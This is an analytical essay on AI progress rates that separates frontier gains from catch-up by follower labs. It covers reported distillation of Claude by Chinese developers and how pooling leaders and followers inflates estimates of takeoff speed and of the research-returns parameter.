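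Byrnes offers a rough check. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and seven years later Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Of this 600-fold saving, Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to learning methods, 2.5 to optimisation and 8 to data, though these are guesses chosen to fit the total. Without the hardware factor, the saving is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, well below most estimates for larger models. We would expect this if methods help more at larger scale, but a single pair of models can't establish that they do. The comparison is also a case of catch-up rather than frontier progress, since nanochat only reached GPT-2's level.

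Byrnes disagrees more directly with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that better algorithms and more efficient use of hardware together gave about a fourfold gain a year. Byrnes takes this to imply at least 3,000-fold progress over seven years, far more than any list of known innovations can explain, and suspects double counting. Suppose a company adds chips and the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40%. If its engineers get the share back to 60%, they may record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, although the only lasting change is that the company has more chips. Anyone who then multiplies that gain by the growth in compute counts the same chips twice. If Amodei's figure included data, that would explain part of the disagreement. They would still disagree about the rest, and Amodei has seen evidence that Byrnes hasn't.

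### What the laboratories disclosed in 2026

Anthropic has since released some of that evidence. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Ho and colleagues' 2025 data already included at least three models estimated to have taken roughly 2.5 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If those estimates are right, some Claude models set new records with less than half the compute of older, weaker models, so more compute can't explain their improvement over those models.

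Turning this into a rate is harder, because the older models may have wasted compute. Kaplan also said that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, which matters for estimates like that of Ho and colleagues. If estimates were too high by the same factor every year, b would shift but rise just as fast. But if outsiders were right about a 2024 model and their estimate for a 2026 model was three times the true figure, they would underestimate the yearly rate by a factor of 1.7, and a measured rate of 6 should have been about 10.

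Kaplan's account is in tension with the idea that progress comes mainly from scaling up a few old innovations. If that were still true, gains should shrink when compute stops growing, but Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. It thought better data was the more likely explanation. The conflict is only partial, because the experiments on scale dependence only cover methods up to 2023, and Anthropic's compute could have grown several-fold while staying below 10^26.

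OpenAI's disclosure is about something narrower. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models, also called log-perplexity:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token)

The sum runs over the N tokens of a text the model hasn't seen, and p is the probability it gave to each token that came next. A lower loss is better. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The 13 models date back to GPT-3.5 and were tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

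Loss ordinarily gets harder to reduce as it falls. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, each tenfold increase in compute removed only about 19% of the remaining loss above the theoretical minimum. A sudden speed-up therefore needs an explanation. Better methods could explain it, but so could more compute. Without knowing how much compute went into each model, we can't use the fall in loss to calculate how fast better methods move the frontier.

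gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a less dramatic cause. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The sharp bend in the curve could then be a backlog arriving together, followed by larger training runs. A rough calculation supports part of this. From February to November 2026 the fitted line falls by about 0.12. Spreading that over the two preceding years as well, and adding the small fall that OpenAI did achieve then, gives about 0.06 a year. The sevenfold acceleration shrinks to less than threefold but doesn't vanish.

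The measurement is also in doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test text was small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may be an artefact.

Even a perfect measure of loss would miss much of the frontier's progress. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but score 127 and 149 on the ECI. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pre-training. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the two models are 0.74 units apart, and with a k of 0.168, a gain that large would take about 80 times as much compute. This estimate ignores the extra compute o3 spends on each answer, but it shows that a large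 advance can leave the loss almost unchanged.

The reverse also happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke its trend and the capability indices did not. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so loss and test scores need not move together, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The sevenfold figure for loss is a ratio between the speeds of improvement in two periods, while the sixfold frontier rate expresses one year's improvement in terms of compute, so the two can't be compared directly.

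The index can also mislead when the leading company changes. In late 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separated the frontier's history by company. The 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both speed-ups, reaching Anthropic a year later, although many people credited the second to AI coding agents. If so, Anthropic's models counted as frontier advances because they set records, but part of their extra speed came from a kind of training that OpenAI had already shown to work.

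## How much of the followers' progress is borrowed from the leaders?

If nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic, even record-setting models can get part of their progress from a rival. Followers presumably borrow more. Some train on the outputs of leaders' models, and nearly all use methods that a leader tried first. But outsiders see a model's scores and seldom its training data, so they can't easily tell how far behind the followers would be without this help. Epoch AI has the best available guess, which is that distillation lets a follower use several times less compute, though probably not ten times less.

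Borrowed progress means gains that depended on the leaders, so the amount of copying doesn't measure it. If a follower trained on a billion words from Claude but would have reached the same score a week later without them, it borrowed only a week of progress.

### Why test scores can't settle it

The direct experiment would be to train the same model twice, with and without the leaders' outputs in its training data. Outsiders can't do this, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They have neither the Chinese developer's base model nor its own training data, and the outputs the developer collected are scattered across the records of several American companies. Even if they had all of these, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

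Comparing finished models doesn't show how much progress is borrowed either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-Bench Verified, the public software test, than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this if coding is easier to copy than abstract reasoning. But CNAS points out that a developer with little money and few chips would produce the same pattern by concentrating on the skills customers pay for.

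Kimi K3 illustrates the problem. Anthropic says Moonshot had used Claude for agent work, coding and vision, and K3 turned out strong on agent tasks and coding but weak in advanced mathematics. The match suggests that K3's strengths came from Claude, but they could also have come from Moonshot's own research, because a company that wants to sell coding agents will both question Claude about coding and put its own researchers to work on it.

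### The documented campaigns

Anthropic published the first detailed figures in February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service. The three laboratories mainly sought Claude's coding, tool use and reasoning abilities. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which can supply rewards for reinforcement learning. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude. The largest campaign was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude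 models*.

Interconnects guessed that each exchange in the February figures contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Applying that guess to every company gives a rough estimate of their token volumes, though Alibaba's exchanges may have been shorter or longer.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
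| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |

For comparison, the samples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 came to about 4 billion tokens, though CNAS uses a figure of 6.4 billion. An equal third of the February total would be 8 to 21 times the CNAS figure, so CNAS overstates the difference when it says that a three-way split would still leave each company with orders of magnitude more. The shares were also far from equal. DeepSeek's was probably smaller than R1's dataset, and Interconnects expected it to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, but MiniMax's was large enough to improve a model's later training noticeably.

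Not all of these tokens became training data. In much distillation, a strong model cleans and rewrites existing text, which can use many tokens to produce a few good ones. Anthropic concluded that its rivals' advances depended "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. Its logs record what the rivals requested but don't measure how much their models improved.

The American government went further in a joint advisory on distillation (September 2026), in which the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of making distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their AI development. The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A big campaign is good evidence that a company wanted the data, but much weaker evidence of what the company gained by training on it.

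Some of the agencies' details are also hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. They say DeepSeek used a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, none of which existed when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and GPT-5 came out only in August. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek kept updating both. In that case, much of the list is irrelevant to the original R1, whose low cost attracted so much attention. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, were available in time.

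Chinese responses range from denial to the argument that everyone does it. China's embassy called the White House's accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) makes it hard to maintain that no distillation took place. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs.

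The most detailed reply is Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). It notes that Stanford and Berkeley researchers trained early open models on GPT outputs, and that the American company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. It also argues, correctly, that Washington overestimates what distillation can do, because a model's answers don't reveal its design. DeepSeek couldn't have learned multi-head latent attention from Claude's replies, for instance. But the essay also expects American restrictions to cause a shortage of good synthetic data and raise the cost of late training, at least for a while. This implies that Chinese developers rely on American models for such data.

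It is well established that distillation happens, but sources disagree about how much it has helped. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

### Which kinds of borrowing narrow the gap?

Epoch AI started from compute instead of from the campaigns. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A follower in that position has to use its compute more efficiently, and Epoch asked which of its three options (own innovation, replication and distillation) would help it more than they help a leader. Only the difference matters for the gap:

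remaining gap = compute gap × (leader's efficiency gain / follower's efficiency gain)

If a leader has a tenfold efficiency gap over a follower, a published method that makes both five times as efficient leaves the gap unchanged. If distillation makes only the follower four times as efficient, the gap falls to 2.5-fold.

By this test, a follower's own innovation doesn't look promising. Developers spend most of their compute on experiments, so a company with more compute can test more ideas. Some of the best ideas, such as the transformer, also save more compute at larger scale. Having little compute does push researchers to try risky ideas that a laboratory with an enormous training run at stake might avoid, but modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Epoch therefore thinks innovation favours the leaders, if anyone.

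Leaders and followers both benefit from replicating each other's work, and leaders may benefit more because followers publish more. Epoch thinks that even economists who consider such spillovers important probably wouldn't expect them to offset a tenfold difference in compute.

Distillation favors followers the most of the three, since a leader has no stronger rival to learn from. Epoch still expects it to shrink a tenfold gap but not close it. Epoch calls this a weak guess and doesn't rule out a breakthrough that could let a compute-poor laboratory compete at the frontier.

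The lag figures allow a rough check on the combined effect. Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows twentyfold a year, as in the previous section's example. The average lag of Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, seven months, is then a gap of 20^(7/12), or about 5.7-fold, in effective compute. A follower that is only 5.7-fold behind with a tenth of the leader's compute must be getting about 1.7 times as much out of its compute as the leader. That is less than the several-fold saving from distillation alone, which would make sense if followers also have a handicap, such as running fewer experiments, that offsets part of the saving. The calculation is only illustrative, because the twentyfold growth is an example and the tenfold gap is for total spending, which may differ from the gap between individual training runs.

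Epoch's test measures what narrows the gap between followers and leaders, which is slightly different from how much followers borrow. Replication counts for almost nothing in the test because leaders benefit from it too. Yet a follower that had never learned about transformers or reasoning models from other laboratories would be years behind. Replication may therefore account for more of the followers' borrowed progress than distillation does, even if it does little to narrow the gap.

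### Large gains, or only a head start?

CNAS makes the strongest case for large gains from distillation. It argues mainly that the gains compound. A model that starts from good examples solves more of the problems set in reinforcement learning, learns more from them, and can then produce better data for its successor. CNAS also argues that companies in a competitive market wouldn't invest in distillation campaigns if the gains didn't justify it. MiniMax, for example, moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

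This behaviour shows that the companies expected the benefit to exceed the cost, but the cost is low. Interconnects describes paid access to a rival's model as a way to get more compute without committing to buying a cluster. A company could sensibly pay for that even to gain only a few points on a benchmark.

The White House memorandum of April 2026 makes more modest claims than CNAS about what the copies can do. In it, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, wrote that distillers don't reproduce the full abilities of American models but can sell similar models for less, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also argued that the borrowed abilities may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

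Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks the gain from distillation is modest and shrinking. A developer typically fine-tunes its model on a teacher model's outputs for about a million prompts, which gives the model a way of reasoning to start from. The developer then still has to generate and filter more data and run extensive reinforcement learning, and this later work accounts for more of the final performance than it used to. Lambert also doubts that followers need the strongest teachers. Open projects have found that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model, and open-weight models may be easier to learn from than closed ones. The main exception to the modest gain is a field new to the follower, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead and a first set of worked answers would help a lot.

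Even if a teacher model contributes only a small share of the final performance, the later gains may depend on it, because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to build on. Beren Millidge replies that a developer can get the same start without a teacher if it uses more compute. It can have its own model answer each question many times, train on the best answers and repeat. In his experience, getting the first few successes is rarely what holds reinforcement learning back. He finds it harder to build a wide variety of practice tasks with grading that the model can't cheat.

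But leaders' models can help with that job too. Anthropic says that distillers also use Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek used it as a grader. A follower has to generate its own attempts, as Lambert and Millidge both stress, but it can get the tasks and the grading from a leader's model. Lambert knows about the grading but thinks the number of samples, at least in the February figures, was too small to matter much. It is unclear whether it matters in a campaign the size of Alibaba's, and this is probably the most important open question between the two camps.

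Millidge also argues that Western laboratories learn from someone else's reasoning too. They pay experts in mathematics, medicine or finance, through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, to solve problems and write down how they did it. Chinese laboratories, like Zyphra, where Millidge works, take their examples from models because models are cheaper and less trouble. If they lost access to those models, they could hire experts instead. This suggests that the followers could replace what they borrow. The two sources still count differently when measuring catch-up, because what a laboratory learns from people it pays isn't borrowed from a leader.

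It is less clear how quickly they could do so. The newsletter Interconnected reported on visits to most of China's leading laboratories and found no data industry comparable to the one that includes Scale and Mercor. One team had tried Chinese data vendors and stopped because the quality was poor. CNAS takes this gap as a sign that Chinese developers depend on distillation, while Interconnected expects the industry to appear as soon as there is demand, because it's easy to enter. Both could be right if followers depend on distillation today but will depend on it much less once they start paying for data.

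Interconnected also argued that distillation matters mostly to independent laboratories such as Moonshot, and much less to those inside large technology companies with their own data. Later figures for Alibaba weaken this view, because it had about nine times as many exchanges with Claude as the three independents in February combined. This doesn't prove that Alibaba depended heavily on distillation, but the company evidently didn't think its own data was enough.

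In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, first published by Lawfare, Sokhansanj (2026) calls for measurement before new restrictions. Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude but makes some of China's strongest models. If distillation were the main driver, MiniMax should have been well ahead. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only what Anthropic detected on its own model. DeepSeek may have relied on other companies' models, and Just Security reports that OpenAI had told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees were harvesting outputs from OpenAI's models. American companies also use distillation. Sokhansanj cites Elon Musk's court testimony that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally distil one another.

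Sokhansanj wants CAISI, the government's testing centre, to find out whether distillation improves dangerous abilities, whether it strips out safeguards, and whether distilling from existing open-weight models would work just as well. CNAS also wants controlled experiments and admits that nobody has directly measured the gains from distillation, but it says policymakers can't wait for the results. Sokhansanj thinks acting before then risks protecting the leading companies' profits more than the public.

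### Natural experiments

Without the direct experiment, the next best evidence comes from cases in which a developer did without some of the usual help.

The cleanest example is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to solve competition mathematics through reinforcement learning alone, without any examples of reasoning to copy. This shows that a good base model can learn to reason without a teacher's worked solutions, at least where a computer can check the answers. But DeepSeek still benefited from the leaders, because OpenAI's o1 had already demonstrated that such training works. R1-Zero's base model, V3, may also have learned from other models' text, either through the distillation that the American agencies allege or because the web contains many chatbot answers. Because Qwen2-Math-7B is older than o1, the test on that model rules out o1's reasoning as the source of its gain, but it doesn't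 rule out the outputs of earlier models.

DeepSeek also gave the final R1 some examples to start from. Millidge describes R1-Zero, the version without them, as less efficient and "slightly wonky", so the examples helped even though the model could learn without them. R1-Zero is weak evidence about agent work or long software projects, which most of the recent campaigns targeted. Success in those areas is harder to check automatically, so a strong grader is more valuable.

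Microsoft's 2026 reasoning model is a more recent test. According to Millidge, Microsoft deliberately developed its reasoning from scratch, without other models' reasoning traces. If it succeeded, a company can build a complete modern model this way, not only a research prototype. Millidge is moderately sceptical that Microsoft removed every trace from its training data, since traces are now all over the internet. The larger problem is that Microsoft has plenty of compute, so its model can show that such a company doesn't need borrowed reasoning, but not how much extra compute a company with less would need to do without it. To measure that, Microsoft would have to train a second version with the traces and compare the compute used.

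In July 2026 Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, as *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* ("White House official accuses Kimi of copying Anthropic, Kimi employee hits back") quotes the response from Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee. He replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that if the accusation were true, Moonshot had set a Guinness record by training a frontier model in 15 days. Other researchers objected that there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations, according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3.

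Xia's figure of 15 days is probably too low, since by scaling01's dates Fable 5 first appeared 37 days before K3. Even 37 days is too short for a full training run, which takes perhaps three months, but it could be enough for some late fine-tuning, because creating and training on such data takes little compute and MiniMax had needed only a day to switch teachers. The American agencies maintain that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for K3. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions exactly one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model, which is compatible with the accusation but doesn't show how much anyone gained.

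The timing makes it unlikely that K3 got most of its ability from Fable 5. But K3 may still owe a lot to earlier Claude models, which Moonshot had been using since at least mid-2025, according to the agencies. K3 is therefore decent evidence that a follower can come close to the frontier without learning much from the newest frontier model, but it is no evidence about whether a follower could do so without learning from any of the leaders' models. If Fable 5 did help Moonshot, the effect should be larger in K3.1 Pro, which came out months later.

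In principle, the most informative test began in April 2026 with the limited release of Mythos Preview, followed by the temporary government restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6. If followers depend on the newest models as teachers, their lag should grow some months after they lose access. Interconnected predicted a temporary setback, mainly for the independent laboratories.

No lag series yet isolates the effect of the interruption, which was probably too brief and incomplete to have a clear one. Anthropic released Fable 5, which was roughly as capable as Mythos Preview, about two months later, and in the meantime followers could still distill from other strong models. The agencies say Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, although OpenAI had released that model only in late April. Withholding a model also makes the measured lag look shorter. A stable lag could therefore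 mean that distillation matters little, that followers kept distilling, or that followers slowed down but withholding hid the change.

Comparing two groups of followers, independent laboratories and those inside large companies, would avoid part of this problem, because any delay in American releases moves the public frontier equally for both. If Interconnected is right, the independent laboratories should have lost ground to the others. But the comparison works only if the laboratories inside large companies distil little, and Alibaba, the most prominent of them, was sending Claude up to nearly three million requests a day.

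## How does mixing the two distort estimates of takeoff speed?

Takeoff speed is how fast AI capabilities would grow once AI does most AI research. It mainly concerns developers that are ahead of all their rivals and so have nobody to borrow from, but the data used to estimate it come from both leaders and followers.

Catch-up can inflate two estimates that takeoff models take from past trends. The first is the pace of the frontier, which gives the starting speed and, roughly, the date when AI could take over research. The second is how much software improves per unit of research effort, which determines whether progress then accelerates or fades.

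### The returns parameter

Suppose a laboratory's software efficiency A, meaning how much capability it gets out of a given amount of compute, depends on all the research effort C it has put in so far:

A = C^r

The exponent r is the returns parameter. Epoch AI explains it in terms of doublings. If doubling the cumulative effort doubles efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. When effort and efficiency both grow steadily, this is the same as

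r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research input

with both growth rates measured in logarithms.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, so new effort arrives at a rate proportional to A:

dC/dt = A = C^r

(dC/dt) / C = C^(r−1)

If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as effort accumulates, even without new hardware. If r is 1, the growth rate stays constant, so progress is exponential. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls, because ideas get harder to find faster than the laboratory gains AI researchers.

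If research input doubles every year, r is the base-2 logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain. Published estimates of that gain of 1.3 times (Byrnes's figure for core learning methods), 3 times (pre-training up to 2023) and 20 times (Scher's overall judgement of the catch-up rate) lead to very different forecasts. The last two columns show how long later doublings of efficiency take compared with the first.

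| Efficiency gain per year | r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.4 | 3.1 times as long | 28,000 times as long |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 0.77 times as long | A tenth as long |
| 20 times | 4.3 | 0.59 times as long | Under a hundredth as long |

When r is above 1, the formula reaches infinite efficiency at a finite date. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so the model can describe only the early part of a takeoff.

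### Which rate belongs in the formula?

The formula needs the rate at which a leader's own research improves its software, and the frontier rate is the closest measure of that. A catch-up rate of 20 measures how quickly developers reach a level that some model had already reached, often with the help of that model's outputs or a known method. Automated researchers at the leading laboratory would have neither kind of help in reaching the next level.

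A catch-up rate also distorts the ratio of efficiency gains to research input. The follower's gain includes ideas that the leaders' researchers found, but the input normally counts only the follower's own staff, which makes the follower's researchers look more productive than they are.

Epoch AI's revision of r shows how easily the two rates get mixed. Published estimates of r were scattered around 1 and relied on an efficiency gain of 3 times a year. Ho now thinks 10 times a year is closer, and expects this to raise r several-fold. With research input doubling every year, the formula gives a smaller increase, from 1.6 to 3.3. But the evidence for 10 includes lines fitted to the cheapest models at a given score, so some of the increase in r comes from catch-up.

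The main estimate of the frontier rate, about 6× a year, gives an r of 2.6. This value is uncertain, since the model families behind the estimate give values from 2 to 4.3. Using the frontier rate removes one known bias, but the remaining uncertainty is almost as large as that bias was.

The research input is uncertain too. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagree. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex coding tool merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days, up from 2% a year earlier. If a laboratory doubles its staff and AI doubles each person's output in the same year, its research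 input quadruples. A threefold efficiency gain then implies an r of 0.8, which is below the threshold, whereas counting only people would give 1.6.

Purchased data raises a similar problem. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) argues that paying people to build practice tasks is more like buying compute than doing research, because a company can keep adding such data by spending more. If an efficiency gain came from a larger data budget, it is weak evidence of what more researchers would achieve. The distinction may matter less once AI can build good practice tasks itself. Epoch AI leaves open whether better tasks alone could sustain an intelligence explosion.

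### When research also needs chips

The simple model assumes that research needs only researchers. In practice, they also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a standard economic formula, called Cobb-Douglas, in which labour L and experiment compute K matter about equally:

research input = L^0.5 · K^0.5

With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research input by a factor of only 1.4. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 2. If research input has been doubling every year, this means efficiency must have more than quadrupled each year. A threefold yearly gain is below that threshold and a twentyfold gain is well above it, so in this version the choice between the two rates determines whether the model predicts an explosion.

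Adding researchers may help even less than that. Cotra notes that a team of ten doesn't do ten times as much in an hour as one person, and a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell applies the point to automated research. According to Epoch AI's summary, a laboratory with millions of virtual researchers might still be limited by how well it can divide their work and combine the results.

Methods that work better at larger scale create another bottleneck. If part of the measured efficiency gain came from bigger training runs, r is too high in takeoff models because that part was wrongly attributed to research. Davidson agrees that this makes r too high but expects the effect to be small. If research input doubles, correcting the yearly gain in his invented example from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers r from 1.7 to 1.3, a much smaller error than the one from using a catch-up rate. Nobody outside the companies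 can check the real figures, and Davidson asks the companies to publish them.

Epoch AI's Ho leans against an extreme explosion because of these bottlenecks, but still gives about a 15% chance of 100,000-fold software progress in one year.

### What pooling does to the pace

Including followers also distorts the other input, the pace of progress. If a forecaster averages the leader's gain of 14 points a year with the follower's 23, the forecast for the frontier will be 13.5 points too high after three years, which is almost a year of frontier progress.

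New entrants can make an industry's total growth accelerate even when no individual company's growth does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing roughly 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic roughly tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it was rising. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once it makes up most of the total, because the acceleration is real only if it can.

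Capability scores can behave in the same way. When fast-improving followers join the sample, the average yearly gain jumps. But newcomers usually start well below the frontier, so they first pull down the end of a line drawn through every model's score, hiding some of the frontier's progress. The line gets too steep only later, as they catch up.

The rapid spread of a new technique can also be mistaken for a lasting rate of progress. The frontier's pace on the ECI rose from 6 to 14 points a year around the time reasoning models arrived. Some of that gain came from introducing reasoning training, which a laboratory can do only once, and some came from scaling it up from a small start. In May 2025 Redwood Research guessed that companies had room to use about 30 times more compute for reinforcement learning than OpenAI had used on o3. If that compute grew tenfold with each generation of models,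 companies would use up the room in about one and a half generations. After that, it could grow only as fast as their total compute. The frontier has kept up its faster pace on the index since then, so either there was more room than Redwood guessed or something else is now sustaining the pace.

When one company adopts such a technique a year after another, as nostalgebraist suspects Anthropic did after OpenAI, their combined record can appear to accelerate twice. But if each company's speed-up had doubled the frontier's pace, the frontier would now be moving four times as fast as it was before 2024, and it isn't. Anthropic's speed-up let it catch up with the frontier and then become the frontier. A forecaster who treats the two speed-ups as successive accelerations of the frontier will expect a third, when the data may show only that two companies adopted the same technique at different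 times.

Withheld models bias the estimate the other way. A constant delay between finishing and releasing models shifts the public trend later without changing its slope. If the delay grows, the public trend flattens, then briefly becomes too steep when a company releases the models it held back. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

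### What a trend of record-setters leaves in

One remedy is to fit the trend only to models that set a record when they came out. This excludes followers that stay below the frontier, which removes most of the bias from pooling and late entry. The trend still includes any follower that overtakes the leader, along with any gains from techniques it borrowed while catching up.

A trend of record-setting models also includes growth in compute. Redwood Research estimated that training compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year and that better algorithms would add another 4.5-fold, for a total of about 16-fold growth in effective compute. If research input doubled every year, treating all of that growth as software progress would give an r of 4 instead of 2.2. That is almost as high as the 4.3 from the catch-up rate, even though every model in the trend set a record. Such a trend is therefore suitable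 for forecasting the pace of the frontier if compute keeps growing, but estimating r from it requires first subtracting compute's contribution.

### Have the leaders sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then fitted the curves to earlier models only and checked how well each one predicted results from the following months.

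| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| ECI | Acceleration |
| METR's time horizon (logarithm) | Acceleration |
| Index of mathematics benchmarks | Acceleration |
| Index built from WeirdML V2 | No acceleration |

Across the first three, a pair of straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The high-level result was the same when Epoch used only record-setters and only the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so followers didn't cause it. Epoch also tried filling in the days between records, because otherwise a company that releases models more often can seem to progress faster.

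We would expect a single change of method to produce two straight lines. If AI were already speeding up its own development in a feedback loop, the curve should keep bending upwards. But several such curves fitted individual measures nearly as well as the straight lines did, so these data, which end in early 2026, don't rule out a feedback loop.

WeirdML may not have shown an acceleration because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on. It also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change reliably. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. AI research includes plenty of that kind of work, but it also involves deciding which experiments are worth running.

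Growth in METR's time horizons, which measure task length, has also sped up. METR first estimated that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

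Horizons may be growing more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with internal data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizon implied by benchmark scores was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A constant ratio would delay automation without changing the rate of growth. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, benchmark trends overstate the pace of progress on the work that matters most for takeoff.

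### METR's assessment of Anthropic

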